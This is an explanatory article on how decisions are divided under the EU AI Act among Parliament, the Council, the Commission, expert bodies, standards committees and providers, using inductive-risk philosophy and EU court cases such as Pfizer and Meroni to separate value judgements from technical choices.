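# Who decides what under the EU AI Act: legislators, the Commission and expert bodies

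## The institutions and legal instruments behind the EU's AI rules

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies and public authorities in all 27 member states directly, without the need for national laws. The EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the aims in Article 1 are to improve the single market, widen the use of trustworthy AI, provide strong safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation.

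These aims can conflict. A stricter test before a product goes on sale may protect health but also slow the market, and Article 1 contains no rule for weighing one against the other. The legislature settled some of these conflicts in the text and left others to the European Commission, expert bodies, standards committees and the companies that build the models. It is easier to tell whether those later decisions are technical or value judgements once it is clear who makes them and in what legal form.

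### What the Act regulates

Most of the Act concerns AI systems, the finished tools that people and organisations use, and the rules for a system depend on what it is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of face images from the internet to build recognition databases. The next level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Providers of these systems must meet requirements that include risk management, data quality and human oversight. A system can also count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter duties to inform people, and the many remaining systems have almost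 no obligations under the Act. Because the level depends on use, the same technique can fall under more than one. Emotion recognition, for example, is illegal in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions, and high-risk in other settings.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the Council and Parliament added to the Commission's original proposal, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025). These models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products, as with the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Because such a model has no single use, the rules depend on its capabilities. A provider is the company or body that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy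 and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also write technical documentation, except for some open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks specific to those models that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act's main proxy for capability is training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations has high-impact capabilities and belongs in the stricter class.

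### The institutions

The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the national governments, together adopt and amend laws such as the AI Act. Neither can start the process alone, because the right to propose a law belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission also issues most of the secondary rules under the AI Act and enforces the Act for general-purpose models.

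The Commission carries out its enforcement through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. Under Article 3(47), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The AI Office can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a risk, and the Commission can impose fines.

National governments keep a voice through the European Artificial Intelligence Board, or AI Board. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 65*, each member state sends one representative, and one of these representatives chairs the Board. The AI Office attends and provides the secretariat but has no vote. The Board advises on guidelines and draft rules, helps national authorities apply the Act consistently, and gives opinions on codes of practice, of which the Commission must take "utmost account".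 It meets fairly rarely, and the European Commission lists ten meetings between September 2024 and November 2026.

The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment for two-year terms it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026). The panel advises the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models. It can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal and reasoned warning that a model may pose a systemic risk.

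The Advisory Forum is a larger body of interested parties. The European Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applications across industry, civil society and academia, and they give technical advice to the Commission and the Board. The Forum cannot issue alerts or make decisions. *Article 67*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires its membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. This suggests the legislature did not expect every question before the Forum to have a purely technical answer.

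Technical standards come from outside the EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation and for electrotechnical standardisation, are private associations of national standards bodies. At the Commission's request, their joint committee, JTC 21, writes standards that set out the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in technical detail.

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems day to day. After the July 2026 amendment, several member states had yet to appoint all of theirs, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an overview by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

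### The instruments, from the law to a company's own rules

Decisions about AI under the Act take one of seven forms, from a law that elected politicians vote on to a document that a company writes for itself.

| Instrument | Author | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| The Act itself | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Binding throughout the EU |
| Delegated act | Commission | Binding; amends or supplements non-essential parts of the Act |
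| Implementing act | Commission, under the control of a committee of member states | Binding; sets uniform conditions for applying the Act |
| Guidelines | Commission, with the AI Board involved | Not binding; explain how the Commission reads the Act |
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Voluntary; following it creates a presumption of compliance |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with providers and other interested parties, under the AI Office | Voluntary; helps a provider to show compliance, but creates no presumption |
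| Safety framework | The provider | None of its own; serves as evidence of how the provider meets its duties |

Delegated acts are based on Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), or TFEU, one of the EU's two founding treaties. Article 290 allows a law to give the Commission power to "supplement or amend certain non-essential elements" of that law. The Commission can use a delegated act to amend the text of the AI Act itself, for example by adding a use to the list of high-risk systems or changing the compute threshold, and the new wording has the same force as the old.

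Article 97 of the Act, reproduced as amended in *Chapter XI* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the conditions for delegated acts. Before adopting one, the Commission consults experts from each member state. It then notifies Parliament and the Council, and the act takes effect only if neither objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. Most of the powers run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

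Implementing acts come under Article 291 of the same treaty. Member states normally carry out EU law, but the Commission receives implementing powers where a law needs uniform conditions across the EU. An implementing act therefore sets out how to apply the AI Act without changing its text. The Commission used one, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454, to set up the scientific panel. The Act also calls for implementing acts on regulatory sandboxes, supervised environments where companies can test new AI systems before selling them.

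The member states supervise the Commission when it does this work, which they would otherwise do themselves. Article 98, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Article 98 Committee Procedure*, refers to a committee under Regulation (EU) No 182/2011, the general EU law on such committees. National representatives on the committee vote on the Commission's draft. According to the Council of the EU, if the committee votes against the draft, the Commission can submit a revised version within two months or take the original to an appeal committee within one.

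This committee control applies only to implementing acts. Parliament and Council control delegated acts, and the national experts whom the Commission consults on them have no vote. Parliament can veto a delegated act but not an implementing act. At least one scholarly account of the AI Act mistakenly extends committee control to delegated acts, an understandable error because committees oversaw both kinds of measure before the Lisbon Treaty of 2009.

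The Commission publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's chronology, the first set, on the banned practices, appeared on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, and a second, on what counts as an AI system, followed on 6 February. A company does not break the law merely by departing from the guidelines, and a court can interpret the Act differently. Providers of general-purpose models would still be unwise to ignore them, because the Commission is also the body that can fine those providers. For AI systems, member states must take the guidelines into account when they set their rules on penalties.

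A harmonised standard begins with a formal request from the Commission. CEN and CENELEC draft the standard and approve it under their own procedures, and the Commission then publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Publication gives the standard its legal effect. A provider that follows the standard counts as compliant on the points it covers until an authority shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that uses another method has to prove that the method is good enough. A standard from two private associations can therefore influence a company more than the Commission's own guidelines, even though the associations are further removed from elected politicians than the Commission is.

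No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one, European Parliament Research reports. A code of practice fills the gap. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the AI Office, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code was an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but Recital 41 of the 2026 amendment, in the Official Journal of the European Union, describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and no presumption of conformity. A provider can decline to sign the code. If its model carries systemic risk and it does not follow a harmonised standard either, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission,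 according to the text of the Act reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

The last instrument is the safety framework, which signatories commit to write under the general-purpose code's chapter on safety and security. In it, the provider sets out how it will test its most capable models, what safeguards it will use, and by what criteria it will judge the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office can examine the framework and find it inadequate, but the company writes it. A company can therefore be the first to give a concrete answer to the political question of how much risk the public should bear, and it does so in the instrument with the least legal force.

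### Timeline

The Act's duties take effect in stages. Its rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products. Parliament and Council postponed both dates in the July 2026 amendment, largely because the standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
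- 13 June 2024: Parliament and Council sign the Act, which enters into force on 1 August.
- 2 February 2025: the first eight bans begin to apply.
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose models begin, as yet without fines.
- 8 July 2026: Parliament and Council sign the Digital Omnibus on AI, which enters into force on 27 July.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin, including fines, and most of the Act's remaining rules apply.
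- 2 December 2026: the ninth ban begins to apply. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.
- 2 August 2027: general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply.
- 2 December 2027: rules begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028: rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

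## Telling value judgements from technical choices

A value judgement is a choice that evidence alone cannot settle, because the answer depends on which harms matter and how much. A technical choice is one that evidence can settle once someone has set the goal. The AI Act does not assign the two kinds of choice to separate instruments. Parliament and the Council wrote a threshold measured in floating point operations into the law, while an engineer who picks the pass mark for a safety test may be deciding how much risk other people face. A document's title and its author's profession are therefore poor guides to which kind of choice is being made, and the content of the decision is a better one.

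### Four kinds of decision

Anyone who regulates a risky product decides, knowingly or not, what to protect, how much risk to tolerate, which legal tool to use, and how to measure the result.

The aim is the most openly political of these choices. Article 1 of the AI Act names health, safety and fundamental rights, but someone still has to interpret them. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, which examines the Commission's original proposal for the Act, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) argue that human dignity, privacy, fairness and the common good each have several competing meanings, and that someone has to pick one before anybody can test a system against it. Leaving a harm out is also a choice, and they point out that the proposal did not cover chilling effects, where people give up lawful activities because they feel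 watched, or the way AI distributes risks and benefits across society.

The tolerated level of risk is the point at which harm becomes likely or severe enough that someone must act. It is rarely zero, because almost every useful product carries some risk. Two people can agree that the aim is to protect health and that a product will seriously injure one user in a million, and still disagree about whether to allow it.

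The instrument is the legal tool, such as a ban, a test before sale, a duty to inform people or a fine. Evidence about what works helps in choosing a tool, but tools also differ in whom they leave unprotected. The Act concentrates its duties on high-risk uses. Orwat and colleagues regard that approach as a value judgement, since it accepts some lesser violations of rights in return for lower administrative costs and more innovation. The Commission had considered rules that would apply whatever the level of risk and found that they would make existing fundamental rights law more effective, but it rejected them because of the cost and the burden on companies.

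The choice of metric can change the aim without anyone announcing it, even though measurement seems the least political part of the work. Differential privacy, for instance, is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result. It measures secrecy, but European and especially German law also protects people's freedom to develop their own identity and to influence decisions about them. A system could therefore score well on the metric and still do the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

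Fairness metrics have the same difficulty. One metric, demographic parity, requires a recruitment tool to select the same share of applicants from each group, while another, equal opportunity, requires the same share of *qualified* applicants from each group. If a larger share of one group is qualified, a tool that makes no mistakes will satisfy equal opportunity but violate demographic parity. Statistics cannot show which metric is fair. Both also concern groups, and a person may reasonably object to being judged on how similar people behaved. Orwat and colleagues cite a Finnish tribunal that accepted this objection in a case about automated credit decisions and criticised the lender for using statistics about other people to assess the applicant.

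### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance that a conclusion drawn from evidence turns out to be wrong. The argument from inductive risk challenges the view that politicians should choose the aim, the level of risk and the metric, after which scientists simply report the facts. A defender of value-free expertise could hold that view and still accept the points above.

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic version of this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Even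 if the statistics were identical, we would want much more confidence about the drug, only because a mistake about it would be much worse.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability, say 90%, and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Rudner had already argued that scientists who report a probability of 90% are still accepting a claim, this time about the probability, on incomplete evidence. Philosophers still dispute this argument, because a person can hold a degree of belief without formally accepting any statement about it.

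Heather Douglas strengthened the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. One of her cases is research on whether dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at slides of the same rats' livers counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline cases as tumours will rarely overlook a cancer but may make the dioxin look more dangerous than it is, while one who leaves them out will tend to make it look safer than it is. A probability that reaches a minister already depends on many such choices, and the minister has no practical way to undo them.

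In a later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but must not replace evidence. A pathologist may count doubtful slides as tumours out of caution, and should state that rule openly, but it is misconduct to report tumours in healthy tissue in order to get a chemical banned.

### One test, two cut-offs

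Suppose an evaluator tests models for a dangerous capability, such as giving serious help with making a biological weapon, and must choose the cut-off score above which a model counts as dangerous. To compare two possible cut-offs, the evaluator runs the test on 20 models already known to be dangerous and 80 known to be safe.

| | Cut-off A | Cut-off B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed, out of 20 | 2 | 6 |
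| Safe models wrongly flagged, out of 80 | 12 | 3 |
| Correct results overall | 86% | 91% |
| Cost if one miss is as bad as 1 false alarm | 14 | 9 |
| Cost if one miss is as bad as 2.25 false alarms | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Cost if one miss is as bad as 10 false alarms | 32 | 63 |

If one miss is as bad as *k* false alarms, the errors under cut-off A are as bad as 2*k* + 12 false alarms, and those under cut-off B are as bad as 6*k* + 3. A is better when 2*k* + 12 is less than 6*k* + 3, which is when *k* is greater than 2.25. Even if two people agree on every number in the first two rows, one who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm should choose B, and one who thinks it is three times as bad should choose A.

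More testing would give better estimates of how often each cut-off goes wrong, but it would not end their disagreement, because it would not determine *k*. Research can inform *k*, for example by estimating how many people a missed model might injure or how much money a delayed release would cost, but someone still has to decide how much delay to accept to prevent one injury.

An evaluator who tries to avoid choosing a value for *k* will probably choose one by accident. Taking the cut-off with the most correct results, which is B, counts every error equally and so sets *k* to 1, even though the rule looks neutral. Hardly anyone would defend that value for biological weapons if they saw it written down.

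The choice also depends on how common dangerous models are, which is an empirical question. Cut-off A misses 10% of dangerous models and flags 15% of safe ones, while B misses 30% and flags 3.75%. If these rates hold but only 2 models in 100 are dangerous, the break-even value of *k* rises from 2.25 to about 27.6, because there are fewer dangerous models to catch and more safe ones to flag by mistake. An expert who knows how common dangerous models are can tell a legislator what each cut-off implies.

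Some choices are purely technical. If a new test missed only 1 dangerous model and wrongly flagged only 2 safe ones, it would be better than both A and B for every positive value of *k*, so nobody would need to discuss values before adopting it. Better science can sometimes remove a value judgement in this way, but one is still needed whenever reducing one kind of error increases the other.

The example simplifies real life by treating all misses as equally bad and weighing them against false alarms regardless of who suffers them. The public bears most of the harm from a miss, while a false alarm falls mainly on the provider and its customers. Some people would refuse any trade-off between the two and insist on a maximum miss rate, perhaps one in ten. That rule is also a value judgement, and it would mean choosing A.

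### Essential elements: what the legislature must decide itself

EU judges have to decide which choices the legislature may leave to others, though they need not settle the debate between Rudner and Jeffrey to do so. Article 290 TFEU, the treaty basis for delegated acts, reserves the essential elements of a law to Parliament and the Council but does not list them.

The fullest answer comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union in *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012), case C-355/10, which concerned border patrols at sea. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU law on crossing external borders, described surveillance in general terms and allowed additional measures on its non-essential elements. In April 2010 the Council used this power to adopt detailed rules for joint patrols, which let border guards stop, board, search and seize ships and take the people on board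 to a non-EU country. Parliament had not used its right to oppose the rules, but three months later it asked the Court to annul them. The Council argued that Parliament could no longer sue, but the Court held that an institution's right to sue does not depend on the position it took earlier.

The Council and the Commission argued that the legislature had chosen to regulate border checks in detail and leave surveillance open, and was entitled to do so. The Court rejected this argument, holding that the decision on what is essential "must be based on objective factors amenable to judicial review". Parliament and the Council therefore cannot make a matter non-essential merely by treating it that way.

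The Court gave two reasons why these rules were essential. First, they required political choices, because someone had to weigh conflicting interests. Depending on the outcome, the same use of force might be compulsory, permitted or forbidden. Seizing a foreign ship could also interfere with another country's sovereign rights. Second, powers to stop people and take them somewhere could interfere with their fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. The Court annulled the whole decision but kept the rules in effect until the EU could replace them, so that patrols would not immediately lose their legal basis.

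Part of the annulled decision, titled "guidelines" and described in the decision as non-binding, covered rescue at sea and where to land the people rescued. The Court disregarded the label because the guidelines formed part of each operation's plan, and the patrols had to comply with that plan. A document called "guidelines" can therefore still be challenged in this way if people have to obey it.

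The case arose under a procedure older than Article 290, but both distinguish essential from non-essential elements. This test leaves a good deal open, because nearly all regulation involves weighing conflicting interests, including decisions that the Commission takes every week without objection. The Court added that the answer depends on the particular field, which makes it hard to apply its result for ships to software. The size of the choice seems to have decided the case, since the rules gave officials coercive power over people and the basic law contained nothing on the subject.

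### Pfizer: who sets the acceptable level of risk

If a choice about risk is small enough to delegate, it could go to scientists or to political institutions. The lower court of the Court of Justice of the European Union, then called the Court of First Instance, addressed this question in *Pfizer Animal Health vs Consejo de la Union Europea* (2002), case T-13/99.

For years, farmers had added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. In December 1998 the Council banned four of them, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in humans, making related medicines ineffective. Nobody had proved that this happened. The EU's own expert body, the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public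 health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. According to a commentary on the case, *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), the committee also wrote that a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance spread from livestock.

Pfizer argued that the Council had pursued "zero risk" and put politics before science, but it lost. The court divided risk assessment into two tasks that may overlap but should not be confused. Scientists estimate how likely and how serious the harm is, and the public authority decides what level of risk is unacceptable for society. The authority can consider how severe the harm would be, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed. It may not demand zero risk or act on pure conjecture.

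The judgment also contains reasoning close to the argument from inductive risk. When the science is incomplete, the authority can wait for more research or act on what it has. The court held that this choice depends on the level of risk the authority considers unacceptable. In Rudner's terms, the Council and the committee disagreed less about the rats and bacteria than about how much evidence a ban required. The committee wanted quantitative data first, while the Council preferred risking a needless ban to risking a possibly irreversible loss of medicines.

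The court left this decision to political institutions on democratic grounds, because the Commission answers to the European Parliament and the members of an expert committee do not. Segnana quotes the court's statement that "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority", and agrees with the court. The official press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), states more bluntly that banning a product is a matter for the public authority with political responsibility, not for the scientists.

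Expert advice still matters under this ruling. The court rejected the Council's claim at the hearing that nothing in the committee's opinion could influence its position. An authority that departs from expert advice must explain why, at a scientific level at least equal to that of the advice. The Council did this partly by relying on the committee's own analysis while rejecting its conclusion. On the same day, in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the ban on a second antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, even though the institutions had not consulted the committee about it. The court stressed that acting without this consultation was acceptable only in exceptional circumstances.

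The weak point in this scheme is its assumption that the scientists' work can be cleanly separated from the politicians'. If Douglas is right, an expert opinion already contains decisions about which error to prefer. The duty to give scientific reasons would then stop politicians from ignoring inconvenient facts, but also make it harder for them to reject a cautious or incautious assumption that the experts built into their assessment. An authority can correct such an assumption only if the experts have disclosed it.

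### Meroni, short selling and the position of the AI Office

Another line of cases concerns bodies outside the EU's main institutions. It begins with *Meroni* (1958), a case from the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. The Community's executive, the High Authority, had let private-law bodies run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap metal, and an Italian steel company challenged the payments they demanded. The Court found the delegation unlawful. In the passage quoted by Patrin (2021), it distinguished clearly defined executive powers, which a court can check against objective criteria, from a wide discretion that lets the recipient make actual economic policy. Delegating such discretion "brings about an actual transfer of responsibility".

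For decades lawyers read *Meroni* as a strict limit on EU agencies. The Court relaxed it in 2014 in a case about an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). After the financial crisis, the legislature had allowed ESMA to restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom asked the Court to strike this power down. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) describes the background worry that agencies would become what the Court's adviser had called "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

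The United Kingdom lost the case. The Court held that ESMA's powers were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review" (quoted in Repasi, 2014, *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*). ESMA could act only if there was a threat to the markets or the financial system with cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. According to the press release *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to adopt emergency* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2014), conditions and criteria limited the agency's discretion. Some discretion remained, because one of these required ESMA to check that a ban would not harm market efficiency out of proportion to its benefits, and no formula determines what is proportionate. The Court accepted that much weighing of interests by an unelected agency because the law had set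 limits on it.

Neither case applies directly to the AI Office. Both concern powers given to a separate legal body that decides in its own name. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its powers stay within the institution that answers to Parliament. The AI Act, Articles 290 and 291 of the treaty, and ordinary review by the courts limit what the Office can do. If the EU turned the Office into an independent agency, as it did with financial supervision, the ESMA conditions would become relevant.

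The concern behind *Meroni* still applies, because responsibility can also shift within an institution if commissioners sign what specialised officials have prepared and few commissioners are able to question it. *Pfizer* is the closer precedent for the scientific panel, because the panel is an advisory body. The standards associations CEN and CENELEC look more like the private bodies in *Meroni*, with the important difference that nobody has to follow their standards.

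### Where the two lines part

The philosophical line depends on what could settle a choice, and the legal line on who may make it. They often give different answers.

*Pfizer* itself involved a value judgement that was not legally essential. The Council banned virginiamycin by amending an existing directive on feed additives, under a procedure in that directive, rather than by passing a new basic law. The Court of First Instance noted in *Alpharma* that the directive allowed regulators to reserve an antibiotic for medical use if there were "serious reasons concerning human health". Because the directive had set that aim, the institutions could decide for themselves how serious the reasons had to be. The AI Act likewise treats its compute threshold as non-essential and lets the Commission change it, although any choice of threshold trades off missing dangerous models against burdening safe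 ones needlessly.

The legislature may also have to make a choice that involves no dispute about values. Even if everyone agreed that inspectors should be able to search a company's offices, the legislature would probably have to grant that power itself under the reasoning in the border case, because such searches interfere with fundamental rights.

The difference is partly one of scale. Value judgements can be small, but the legal test reserves only the large ones to Parliament and the Council. If every choice that involved a value judgement had to go through the full legislative procedure, the EU could not set any safety limit without a vote in Parliament. As a result, the smaller judgements receive little outside control once they are lawfully delegated. In *Pfizer* the court asked only whether the institutions had made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion,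 and it expressly left them to decide the acceptable level of risk.

Article 290 does not apply directly to a company that writes risk acceptance criteria for its own model, even if those criteria affect more people than most delegated acts do.

### Three test questions

A finding that a decision is lawful therefore leaves open whether it is technical. Three questions help to find out:

1. Would people who had the same facts still disagree?
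2. Does the choice change who bears the harm?
3. Did the law give a criterion that settles it?

The first question identifies value judgements in the strict sense. People often disagree because they have different facts or have misread the same ones, so the test is whether they would still disagree if both sides accepted all the evidence. In the cut-off example they would, as long as one side puts *k* below 2.25 and the other above it.

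The second question is how much the choice matters. Two people may disagree over the layout of a form without anyone else needing to worry about it. A choice deserves more attention when it moves harm from one group to another, especially when the people who decide belong to the group that gains. A provider that sets its own cut-off bears all the consequences of each false alarm but only some of the consequences of each miss, so it has a reason to prefer B.

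The third question shows who made the value judgement. If the law set a maximum miss rate of one in ten, an evaluator who chose A over B would be applying the legislature's judgement. The evaluator's work would be technical, even though setting the limit was a value judgement. When the law uses words such as "serious", "appropriate" or "acceptable", it identifies what the next body must consider but leaves the judgement to that body.

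| Choice | Same facts, still disagree? | Changes who bears the harm? | Does the law settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off A or cut-off B | Yes | Yes, the public or the provider | Only if it fixes *k* or a maximum error rate |
| A test with fewer errors of both kinds | No | No, both sides gain | No need |
| Ban on virginiamycin | Yes | Yes, future patients or farmers and Pfizer | No, "serious reasons" leaves it open |
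| Powers of border guards at sea | Yes | Yes, mainly the people on board | No, the basic law had no rule |
| Emergency ban on short selling | Yes, at the margin | Yes, traders or the wider market | Partly, through strict conditions |

The answer is likely to be "partly" in many cases, because legislators usually give a body some guidance but seldom enough to make its decision automatic. It then helps to ask which of the four decisions the law left open. A body that may choose only the method of measurement usually has less room for value judgements than one that may also set the tolerated level of risk, though the cut-off example shows that the choice of method can sometimes set the level by itself.

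## What Parliament and Council decided themselves

Parliament and the Council settled some value questions in the AI Act almost completely, such as which practices to ban. On systemic risk, the part of the Act that matters most for the largest models, they wrote a definition and four duties but left open most of the difficult choices these involve.

### Aims, exclusions and bans

Article 1 requires a "high level of protection" that extends to democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, which it counts among fundamental rights, but it does not indicate how high that level is. The 2026 amendment left this wording unchanged, according to a comparison of the original on ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, with Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy.

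Parliament and Council also set the scope of the Act, in Article 2. The article excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, as well as systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. The military exclusion is political, because member states keep responsibility for their own national security. It does not depend on the size of the risk, since an autonomous weapon can do more harm than software that sorts job applications. An expert body therefore cannot bring weapons under the Act by finding that they are dangerous.

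The bans in Article 5 are the clearest value judgements in the Act. The original eight covered manipulative techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, crime predictions that rely only on a person's profile, untargeted scraping of face images, emotion recognition at work and in schools, biometric sorting of people by traits such as religion, and live biometric identification by police in public places. Several have exceptions. For example, police may use live identification under strict conditions to search for a missing person. Article 97, which lists every power to adopt delegated acts under the Act, includes none over Article 5, so only a new law can add or remove a ban.

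Parliament and the Council amended the Act in 2026 to add the ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, provides a copy of the amendment in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider may not sell a system intended for this purpose. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

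The legislature described the harm in great detail. Recital 12 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) excludes cartoonish bodies and the brightening of an existing intimate picture from the ban. Under the same recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recital sets no acceptable failure rate for image generators, so even with a ban, someone below the legislature has to decide how much risk to tolerate.

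### The high-risk list

For high-risk uses, Parliament and the Council wrote a list and let the Commission amend it within limits. The list, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, contains 25 uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It includes credit scoring but not financial fraud detection, although a bank customer wrongly suspected of fraud may suffer more than one with a poor credit score. It also covers pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance.

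The Commission may add a use or change an entry only if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already on the list (Future of Life Institute, *Article 7*). It could probably add car insurance, which resembles the entries under essential services. It could hardly add companion chatbots for harming lonely users, because companionship is outside all eight areas.

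Article 7 gives the Commission eleven criteria for comparing risks but doesn't weight them. They include whether the system has already caused harm, whether people can realistically opt out, how vulnerable they are and what benefits the system brings. To find that an unfair insurance price is as bad as an unfair exam mark, the Commission has to make a value judgement about two different kinds of harm. The legislature settled one such question in advance by barring the Commission from treating an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, even if technical means of reversing it exist.

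The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Parliament and the Council postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7, so the article does not apply until 2 December 2027.

Providers also have some influence over which systems the high-risk rules cover. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets certain conditions. The provider makes that assessment itself, but it must document its reasoning and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

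### The definition of systemic risk

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, a critique of the Act, Stockholm University legal scholar Carey (2025) points out that the Act never defines "high-risk" as a concept and relies on functions and lists instead. For systemic risk, the legislature wrote a definition but no list. The definition is a single sentence in Article 3(65), and each of its phrases, quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 3*, settles some questions and leaves others open.

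| Phrase | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" | Risks from narrow AI tools do not count | Whether a risk counts if weaker models pose it too |
| "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach" | The impact must be large and occur in the EU | How large "significant" is, and how to measure reach |
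| "or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | The harm need not have happened yet | Who must be able to foresee it, and on what evidence |
| "on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole" | Which interests the law protects | Which harms to them matter most |
| "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain" | A harm that cannot spread does not count | How far it must be able to spread |

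The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It gives no formula for combining them, so it does not determine whether a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe is worse than a near-certain but modest harm.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Carey calls this definition recursive, and its standard rises whenever a stronger model appears. A model that led the field in 2024 is well behind in late 2026, so on this definition alone it would drop out of the stricter class, even though it can still do anything dangerous it could do in 2024. The separate compute threshold may keep it in.

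"Specific to" is just as ambiguous. Many fairly weak models can write convincing false news stories, so disinformation may not count if a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only when weaker models do not pose it. Disinformation probably does count if it is enough that greater capability makes the problem worse.

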